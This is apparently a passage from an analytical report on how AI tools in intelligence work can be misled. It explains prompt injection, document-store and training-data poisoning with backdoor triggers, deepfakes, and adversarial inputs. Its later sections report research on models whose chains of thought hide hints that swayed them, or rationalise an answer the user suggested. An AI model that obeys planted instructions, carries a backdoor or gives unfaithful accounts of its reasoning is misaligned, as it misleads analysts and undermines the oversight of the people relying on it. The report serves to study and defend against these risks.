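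A speed check cannot catch a spoofed track that follows a normal tanker route at a normal tanker speed. Exposing the spoofing took evidence independent of AIS, in this case satellite pictures. If a language model has only the AIS record and is asked which ships crossed the blockade line, it should name the *Khat Shekan*.

These cases show that false signals reach the records that intelligence tools use. They don't show how often a language model has repeated one, and no public report documents such an incident. They also include only spoofing that somebody detected, so a forger who copied the identity of a real ship with a real history might never be counted. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that some shipping companies are retraining their crews in traditional navigation, which doesn't depend on satellite signals.

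### Fabricated posts and images

Forging a post requires even less access than sending a false signal. The forger needs an account on a site that the intelligence tool monitors, and the post has to look relevant enough for the tool to collect it. A language model can compare the forged post only with the other posts in its context and with what it learned in training.

Such fakes once took a skilled team, but *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) argues that nearly any actor in a conflict can now generate realistic audio, video and text of an opponent's leaders. Besides the Zelensky video, Dumbacher cites a 2023 deepfake that led people to believe Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to declare full mobilisation, an event that early-warning analysts look for.

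People have also forged satellite pictures, which carry more authority than a stranger's video. In November 2014 Russia's Channel One broadcast what it presented as a satellite picture of a Ukrainian fighter firing at Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. Bloggers soon traced parts of the crude fake to older images online. In 2021 Bo Zhao and colleagues at the University of Washington used a neural network to produce plausible satellite images of Tacoma in which the buildings resembled those of Beijing or Seattle. A service that receives pictures directly from its own satellites is hard to fool this way. The risk is greater for pictures that arrive through social media or a news site, with no record of which satellite took them.

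During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, many X users asked xAI's chatbot Grok whether posts were true. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined its replies about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport. Grok sometimes confirmed the damage and sometimes denied it, occasionally within the same minute. The fake worked when Grok confirmed the damage, but the inconsistent answers suggest that the model was also guessing, so the episode is not purely a case of spoofing.

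Fabricated posts could matter in nuclear warning because officials checking an alarm might, according to Dumbacher, look at social media and foreign news for context and accounts from the ground. Suppose, using invented figures, that posts describing explosions appear in 60 per cent of real attacks and 1 per cent of false alarms. Finding such posts then multiplies the odds of a real attack by 60. If a crisis fills the internet with fakes, so that similar posts turn up in 30 per cent of false alarms, finding them only doubles the odds. This can happen even if nobody forges a post about that particular alarm. An official who still multiplies by 60 will be far too confident that the attack is real, and one who has learned to ignore such posts may dismiss the first genuine reports of an attack.

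It is harder to say how often fakes change a decision. The best-known fakes are known because people exposed them, and the Zelensky video doesn't seem to have led any unit to surrender. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, accepts that fakes are becoming easier to make and harder to spot, but argues for relying on better institutional checks rather than digital ones. Intelligence services have long experience of forged documents, but a tool that summarises thousands of posts before an analyst reads any of them may bypass that experience.

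### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input exploits how a model reads, and it need not contain anything false to a human reader. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) traces the idea to Szegedy and colleagues, who found that altering an image in ways too small for people to see could greatly change a neural network's output.

Tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier partly because it combines contributions from a very large number of pixels, so small effects add up. If slight changes to 10,000 pixels each raise the score for "missile" by only 0.001, the score rises by 10. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, which is why ordinary camera noise does little harm. Another explanation, which Halder and colleagues attribute to Ilyas and colleagues, is that networks learn patterns that predict the right label in training but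 that people neither see nor use. An adversary can alter those patterns without visibly changing the object.

The attacker usually needs detailed knowledge of the model, or of one similar enough for the same input to fool both, and some control over what the sensor records. In intelligence work, that control is harder to get than the knowledge. An adversary can't edit a picture inside another country's satellite, but can change what is on the ground. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed in 2018 that a few black and white stickers on a stop sign caused a classifier to label it a speed-limit sign in 85 per cent of video frames taken from a moving car. The researchers had full access to the classifier, which recognised only road signs. Haze and changing angles make the view from orbit less predictable, and there is no public case of an army defeating a missile-warning classifier this way. Camouflage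 and inflatable decoys already deceive both people and software, and they work without any knowledge of the model.

### Prompt injection

Unlike image classifiers, language models can treat text in a document as an instruction. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing such text in a document the model will read. The attack is possible because the model receives the user's request and the documents as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the user's request priority, but nothing in the model's computation guarantees that it will. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only a way to get the document into the material it reads.

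Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 on Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose behaviour changed in response to text on web pages it read for the user. People have since tried it for personal gain. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research preprints with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to judge the paper favourably, though it did not establish that any review had changed. Developers now train models to resist such text, but how well this works varies by model and by attacker.

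Intelligence work is unusually exposed to spoofing because much of its material comes from the adversary. A state that expects another service to intercept a message, or to download a document from a ministry's website, can word the text to influence a model that reads it. The model might then summarise a shipping manifest accurately but leave out one line, and the analyst would have no reason to look for the missing line.

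An analyst who finds the omission may blame the model, because the summary does not match its source and a test that compares the two would count the mismatch as the model's own error. But the document caused the omission. If the service switches to a model that hallucinates less, the same document may mislead that model too.

### Planted documents in a document store

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data or document store so that the model later gives wrong answers. The document store is easier to poison because an attacker only needs to be able to add documents to it (*TRIS*, 2026). When a tool searches the open web, anyone who can publish a page can do this.

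The strongest published result comes from PoisonedRAG, an attack study by Zou and colleagues. *TRIS* reports that five planted texts per question made the system give the attacker's chosen answer more than 90 per cent of the time. A large document store offers little protection, because the model reads only the few passages that the search returns. If the search returns five passages and all of them are planted, the model reads no genuine documents, however many the store holds.

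PoisonedRAG's texts were written for particular questions, however, and an adversary rarely knows how an analyst will phrase one. *Architecture Matters* (2026) therefore tests an ordinary false document, which reaches the model only if it happens to resemble the question, separately from one that an adversary built for the attack. The distinction also helps separate spoofing from honest mistakes, since many document stores contain wrong documents that no adversary wrote.

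*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the effects of a planted document can persist across questions and sessions, whereas a prompt injection in a single email affects whoever asks about that email. Classified stores are harder to reach from outside, but they take in open-source material every day, and a false document that enters with it may look more trustworthy because it is in a classified store.

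### Poisoned training data

Training data seems a less promising target, because a large model learns from hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of those tokens, which for large models means an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

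The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. In this case, the behaviour was outputting gibberish. The researchers measured it with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

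With 100 documents the backdoor failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the effect. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, out of 260 billion for the 13-billion-parameter models, so their share was

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

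For the smallest models, the poisoned share of the training data was 0.0035 per cent. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments, including one where a phrase made the model switch from English to German and one that poisoned a later stage of training. If the number of documents needed stays constant while training sets grow, larger models become easier to poison, because an attacker has more places to plant the documents.

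The finding has narrower implications for intelligence than readers might infer from the headline number. Gibberish is easy to notice, and an adversary would more likely want a fluent false assessment. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they found that more training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. A backdoor also works only if the trigger phrase later appears in the prompt, so an adversary would have to get the phrase into a document that the analyst's tool reads.

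The attacker must also get the documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for text that outsiders add to web pages as comments. About 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the comments they inserted into copies of such pages, and 5.5 per cent of those survived filtering for language and quality:

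$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

An attacker would therefore have to try roughly 100,000 pages or more to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automation, but they simulated the process instead of posting anything. They also used the published filters of one open project, and commercial developers may filter differently.

They also trained models on text favouring one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, which is closer to propaganda than gibberish. When 0.1 per cent of the training tokens were poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary instruction training, the difference fell to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, it fell only from 18.6 to 7.4 points. Later training seems to remove much of this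 kind of poison, and more of it in larger models, though even 1.3 billion parameters is tiny by current standards.

Asking a model directly about a poisoned fact can greatly overstate how much the poisoning affects decisions based on its answers. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about capital cities. When asked directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases. The models also played a game in which they answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether groups of cities included a country's capital, and a fixed program used the answers to choose one of eight cards naming cities. The program picked the false capital in only 2.7 to 21.3 per cent of games.

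It could also miss damage. At a lower dose, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so a tester would have passed those facts. Yet those 15 facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which poisoning changed a correct choice to the false one. A card game is very different from a threat assessment, but an evaluator who quizzes a model on known facts also assumes that a model that answers correctly will make correct decisions.

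### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known claim that a state is already doing this concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, concluded that the sites were aimed at chatbots rather than people. The group's researchers call the tactic "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. One sign of it is that hardly anyone reads the sites; The Decoder reports that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

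NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories 33 per cent of the time, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Sadeghi and Blachez also wrote that the network's 3.6 million articles from 2024 "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", but a test of 15 stories can't establish that.

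Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a very different figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each place, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5 per cent, supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, or 8 per cent, but only four of those used the link to support a falsehood.

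All of the links appeared in answers to narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to "data voids", topics on which a search finds few reliable sources, so the chatbot uses unreliable ones. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full prompts and scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. The last criticism is hard to assess because nobody outside NewsGuard can check how it sorted the answers, though its published breakdown, as The Decoder gives it, does have a separate category for answers that identified the disinformation, at 48 per cent.

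The reply also has weaknesses, some of which its authors acknowledge. The 416 answers cover only 13 prompts, all in English and all from one day in April 2025. The percentage in both studies depends largely on the choice of prompts, so neither 33 nor 5 per cent is an estimate of how often ordinary users see Russian disinformation.

The reply's main inference is also weaker than its data. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would produce Pravda links across many kinds of prompt. But a network trying to influence chatbots would succeed first in data voids, where it has the least competition. A void explains why a chatbot used a bad source, but not who put the source there or why. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people may create voids artificially. An article in Lawfare takes a middle position, attributing some failures to the unintended effects of widely spread stories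 and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems.

The better-supported conclusion is that the network has little effect on questions that many reliable outlets cover, and some effect on obscure ones. The risk is therefore greater for an intelligence analyst than for someone asking a chatbot about an election. The analyst's questions about a minor port or a provincial garrison often fall in a data void, where a planted page may be the only one on the subject.

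Neither study shows that Pravda articles have changed a model through training. The studies tested chatbots connected to search engines, and a link in an answer shows that the chatbot found the page while answering. The network's articles could still enter training data indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda sites cited in Wikipedia articles, which developers commonly use as training data, and in the notes that X users add to misleading posts.

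### A planted half-story

Spoofing and hallucination can combine in one sentence. Suppose a monitoring tool covers Velda, an invented town with a missile garrison, and collects two items on Thursday night. One is a genuine notice closing the airspace over a nearby test range on Friday. The other is a post that an adversary planted, with a photograph of lorries and the caption "Leaving the north gate all evening". The model writes: "The missile regiment at Velda left its garrison on Thursday night ahead of a launch on Friday."

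The false warning required both the adversary's forged post about lorries and the model's own errors. The model reported the lorries as a regiment and the airspace closure as a launch. A faithful model would have written that one unverified post describes lorries leaving the gate and that a notice closes the airspace on Friday. Its summary would still have included the forgery, but as a claim about lorries from an unknown source, which is much less alarming. Without the post, the same model might have reported a routine test.

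Leaving the story unfinished helps the adversary because there is no post announcing that the regiment has left, and so none to debunk. An analyst who follows the summary back to its source will find that the post exists and that its photograph appears to support at least half of the sentence. The photograph could even be genuine, showing laundry lorries on their weekly run. Using it would still be spoofing if the adversary chose and captioned it to produce the wrong conclusion, because crafted input need not be false.

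Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment used real posts and had a similar result. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales announced legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Models trained on the false posts presented arson arrests as fact in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. They did so in seven of nine public briefings. They often repeated the claim without the figure, and models still produced it when the training posts kept the misleading wording but gave the correct number, 24.

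The posts were in these models' training data rather than in a prompt. They made up 1.76 per cent of the training tokens, far more than an outsider could expect to place in a commercial model's training data. But the result fits the Velda case, where correcting the number did not remove the story built around it.

An adversary can also try more than once. If a model completes a planted half-story in the desired way only 5 per cent of the time, and the adversary plants 20 unrelated ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for errors in a long report. An error rate that seems tolerable in ordinary use can therefore be high enough for an adversary who controls how often the model encounters planted material.

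Investigators can't tell from the sentence about Velda whether the adversary expected the model to add the regiment. They can still check whether a document supports each claim and whether that document is genuine. The claim about the lorries is supported by a forged post, while no document supports the claim about the regiment. If the service later discovers the forgery and deletes the post, the model's sentence may remain in a saved summary that a search for the post would not find.

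## Why a model's internal reasoning is hard to inspect

If a model describes the *Marit Holm*'s steel cylinders as rocket-motor casings, an analyst can check the manifest and see that it lists no casings. But the analyst can't tell from the manifest why the model used that term. The cause could be the clerk's message about the Karsa works, a leading question from the analyst, a planted document or a phrase that was common in the training data. If the analyst knew the cause, they would also know what else in the summary to distrust.

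Three obstacles make it hard to find what caused a model's answer. The analyst may have no access to the model's parameters or to the numbers it computes from them. Someone with access will find billions of numbers that don't match ideas one to one. And if the analyst asks the model to explain its answer, it may produce an unfaithful explanation, one that does not reflect what caused the answer. A better contract could solve the problem of access but not the other two, although people often call all three "the black box".

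### Who has access

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the model's parameters, or weights, on servers it controls, and customers send text in and get text back. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Pentagon staff use commercial models from Google, OpenAI and xAI through GenAI.mil, and the buyer of such a model normally sees only its inputs and outputs unless the contract provides for more. Some developers show customers a summary of the chain of thought instead of the full text.

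Classified work adds another difficulty, because tracing how a model arrived at an answer requires both the parameters and the exact input. The developer's specialists have the parameters but may not have clearance to read the intercepts in the input, and the intelligence service probably lacks specialists of its own. The service could get clearance for a few researchers, or give uncleared researchers an unclassified prompt that resembles the real one. But a small change in wording can change a model's answer, so researchers working from the substitute might end up explaining a different computation.

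Besides the analyst's question, the input includes the system's standing instructions, any passages that a search program retrieved and the earlier conversation. If the platform did not save all of this, even the developer cannot repeat the computation. Repeating it also requires the version of the model that gave the answer, and keeping old versions takes deliberate effort in a department that wants new models in use within 30 days of their release.

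Open-weight models avoid much of this trouble. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) released free software that partly traces the steps popular open-weight models take to produce an output. An intelligence service could run such a model on its own network and trace how it handles classified prompts without showing them to outsiders. Its staff would then have to interpret the results.

### How concepts overlap

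A model's parameters stay fixed while it is in use. For each new input, the model uses them to compute other numbers, called activations. It keeps a list of activations for each token position, and each layer adds information to that list.

A single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, so one number in the list usually doesn't stand for a single concept such as "missile" or "brewery". Researchers attribute this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept is then a combination of many numbers, which also contribute to other concepts. Such a combination is a direction, just as north-east is a combination of north and east. Researchers call a concept represented this way a "feature", although Lindsey and colleagues admit that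 the notion is still fuzzy.

Suppose a tiny model has only two numbers with which to represent three concepts. It could use three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{missile} = (1,\ 0), \quad \text{brewing} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad \text{shipping} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If a text involves several concepts, the model adds their pairs together. A concept's strength is measured by multiplying the stored pair by the concept's pair, number by number, then adding the two products and treating a negative result as zero.

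| Concepts in the text | Stored pair | Missile | Brewing | Shipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brewing | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Missile and brewing | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model represents a concept perfectly when it occurs alone. When missile and brewing occur together, the measurement of each falls by half. When all three concepts occur, their pairs of numbers add up to two zeros, which is also what the model would store for a text about gardening that contains none of them.

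Looking at one number at a time reveals even less. If the first number is 0.5, missile and brewing could both be present at full strength, or missile could be present alone at half strength. If it is −0.5, it could equally indicate brewing or shipping.

Superposition works much better in real models, because their lists have thousands of numbers and most concepts are absent from any given passage. With 1,000 numbers, two random directions typically overlap by about 3 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the example. A model can therefore store far more than 1,000 concepts with little confusion, as long as few of them occur together.

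In the example, the three directions were known from the start. A researcher studying a real model has only the lists of numbers, and knows neither the directions nor how many concepts there are. Researchers who already have a concept in mind can train a probe, a small classifier that tests the activations for it. They need another method to find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

### Tracing the steps behind an answer

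Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the parts of the model that process information within each token position. This network has 30 million features, and only a few are active at a time, which encourages each one to represent a single recognisable concept. To label a feature, the researchers looked at passages in which it was active.

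They could then build an attribution graph for one token of the model's output, showing which features were active and how much each one strengthened or weakened the others and the final token. The researchers removed the features that contributed little and grouped similar remaining ones by hand. Because the second network imitates the model imperfectly, a graph is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, they suppressed or activated features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

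For example, when given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The method had recovered the intermediate step through Texas, which a reader could not have seen because neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned Texas.

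### How a familiar name can lead to an invented answer

The same study found one mechanism behind hallucination. When the researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball", although it had no information about anyone of that name. When they asked the question in the chat format, it replied that it could find no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced this reply to features they labelled "can't answer", which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names make the "can't answer" features more active.

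When the question was about Michael Jordan, the features for Jordan activated features that represent known people and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". The researchers also induced a hallucination by activating the known-answer features during the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

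This arrangement fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the default refusal. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, to name a paper by Joshua Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

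Kalai and colleagues explain why training leads models to guess in general, and this study shows how one model came to guess in a particular case. If larger models work in a similar way, questions about obscure details of well-known subjects would be the riskiest. A model might admit it has no record of the *Marit Holm*'s last port of call but invent a port when asked the same question about a famous warship.

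The evidence for the mechanism is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to push features well beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, which suggests to them that they found only part of the mechanism.

### What attribution graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A trained person can sometimes spot the key steps in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, but checking it takes longer. Anthropic said the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, and that analyzing chains of thought thousands of words long would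 require better methods and perhaps help from AI.

Each graph explains a single token of output. For a report with 40 claims, one graph for the most important word in each claim would take 40 to 80 hours. If a quarter of the graphs succeeded, researchers could explain about ten claims.

The method also takes as given which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point. A graph might show that "Karsa" in the clerk's message contributed to the word "casings", but not why the model drew on that message rather than on the brewery supplier's address, which may be what the analyst most wants to know.

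The graphs also do not explain why a feature stayed inactive. In one experiment, the model began to comply with a disguised request for dangerous instructions, and the graph did not show why the features that normally lead to a refusal had hardly responded. The researchers had to compare several graphs and run further tests to find a plausible explanation. After a missed attack, investigators would face a similar problem in working out why the system had not responded to the track.

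A search that finds nothing wrong is therefore only slightly reassuring. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden fault, and that a search would find a fault a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. These numbers are invented. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a fault is still

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.75}{0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9} \approx 7.7\%$$

Lindsey and colleagues similarly warn that a safety audit using their method would very likely miss important computations.

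### Words the model has not written

A newer method from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, takes far less labour. It estimates which words the activations at a given point make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and let $h_{\text{final},t'}$ be the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The researchers measured how a small change in the first list shifts the second, and averaged the result over many positions in 1,000 texts:

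$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying a list of activations by $J_\ell$ estimates its effect on the last layer. The model's usual final step then turns this estimate into a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words. Averaging over many texts is meant to pick out what the model is generally ready to put into words, rather than what it writes next in one text.

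In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through, the list of words included "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one. In another example, the model read suspicious search results, and the list included words that identified them as a prompt injection. An intelligence service would want such a signal.

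The words also seem to affect what the model reports. When asked to think of a sport and name it, the model chose soccer. After the researchers swapped the directions for "soccer" and "rugby", it answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representations of various concepts into the part that the lens can express and the rest. The first part accounted for about 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the activations, but changing it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they changed the rest.

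Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who had helped develop the theory of human consciousness that inspired it. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes several rounds of exchanges with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, during which Anthropic's paper changed partly in response to their questions. That is more scrutiny than most company research gets before publication, although Anthropic chose the reviewers. An analyst needs to know whether the list includes everything that shaped the answer, which matters more for their work than whether Claude has anything like a conscious workspace.

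Another of the paper's experiments shows that a model can use a concept that doesn't appear in the list. The model was given a passage that called for a verb in the past tense. When asked for the next word, it chose a suitable verb, but "past" never appeared in the list. When asked when the events took place, "past" did appear for the same passage. The model had evidently used the tense both times. So if "missile" is missing from the list, the model may still have treated the cylinders as missile parts.

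A word's presence on the list is also ambiguous, and the list does not show how its words relate to one another. If "missile" is near the top, the model may have classified the cylinders as missile parts, considered and rejected that possibility, or just read the word in a document. The basic method covers only concepts that fit in a single token, which would exclude "rocket-motor casing". Its results for roughly the first third of the model's layers are mostly uninterpretable.

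### Asking the model for its reasons

An analyst who cannot look inside the model can still ask it why it gave an answer. The model will nearly always give a reason, but nothing in the way it generates text requires that reason to match the computation that produced the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, but it can leave out something that influenced the answer more.

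Lindsey and colleagues found unfaithful explanations of this kind when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly. In one case its answer described using a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In another, the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The model had to find an intermediate value and multiply it by 5, and it got 0.8 for that value by working backwards from 4. Its written steps looked like a calculation that happened to confirm the user's answer. An analyst who asks "These are the casings we have been expecting, aren't they?" could get a rationale worked backwards from the suggested answer in the same way.

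Researchers can test a model's explanations on a larger scale without looking inside the model. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change. They then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with six kinds of hint and questions from two standard benchmarks. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is faithful. Chen and colleagues also found that when training led models to exploit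 hints more often, the models acknowledged doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

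These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but they are not evidence that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test and 39 per cent in the earlier one. Young suggests the scores differ because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the tests and the judges applied different criteria. The choice of judge makes a large difference. When Young used keyword searches backed by a panel of three models instead of a single model as judge, the overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent.

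How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. The rate was 79.4 per cent for a hint about a stolen answer key, 53.9 per cent for a hint that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, and 35.5 per cent for a hint that the model itself had given the answer in an earlier conversation. The last two hints are much closer to what happens in an office, where an analyst might mention what a senior colleague believes or what yesterday's summary concluded.

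Young found an even larger gap between the chain of thought and the final answer. By a rough keyword measure, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt told models to select exactly one option, so a short answer with no discussion was reasonable. Whatever the reason, a commander who receives only such an answer will not see the hint's influence.

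### Influences from documents and tools

In Young's test, the hint was part of the user's question. An analyst's tool also reads emails, search results and stored documents, any of which could influence its answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, 2026) tested whether the source makes a difference. They gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics, and asked questions that people with different preferences would answer differently. In one scenario, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees.

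The clue to the preference appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool the model had supposedly called. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. For answers that matched the preference, Gema and colleagues then checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer. A passing mention of the preference did not count.

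All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, with differences ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also recorded it less often when the clue was raw material. Some models followed tool clues less often too, which leaves fewer chances for hidden influence. Even so, as a share of all the cases Gema and colleagues analysed, tailored answers with no recorded decision were more common with tool clues on every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

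The study's setting resembles an analyst's in one respect, because the model had to infer what someone wanted from material it read while working. If a folder of emails shows that a commander expects to find weapons on the *Marit Holm*, the model could lean towards "casings" without mentioning the emails. However, the study involved a political preference rather than intelligence, and it included no closed models.

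Instructions did not reliably close the gap between how openly models acknowledged clues from tools and clues in the user's message. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer, which is roughly what intelligence standards require of human analysts. The gap narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about clues in the user's message. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning did not reliably close the gap either.

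The researchers also used another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect the tailored answers. It gave the tailored answer a higher suspicion score than an untailored one in a little over 70 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Letting it read the chain of thought improved this by one or two percentage points when the clue was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the clue came from a tool. An older, weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, improved by two to three points in every condition, so the chain of thought contained some useful information.

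*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary benchmark questions, without the planted clues that the experiments above used to sway models. For instance, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one ship is older than another and when asked whether it is younger, and give a different argument each time. Models that write out long reasoning were more faithful, but not entirely. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

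### Why a written rationale can still be useful

A rationale can contain good evidence even if it did not cause the answer. Suppose the model's rationale for the label "casings" is that the cylinders have the same diameter as a known rocket motor. The analyst can look up both measurements, and a match supports the label however the model arrived at it. If the manifest gives no diameter, the analyst has found a source error.

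The rationale is much less useful for finding what the model left out. The comparison of diameters could be correct even if the analyst's leading question was the real influence on the answer. In that case, the model might have found an equally neat reason for calling the cylinders brewing tanks if the question had suggested that. Checking whether the stated reasons are true does not show whether the model would have changed its answer if they had been false.

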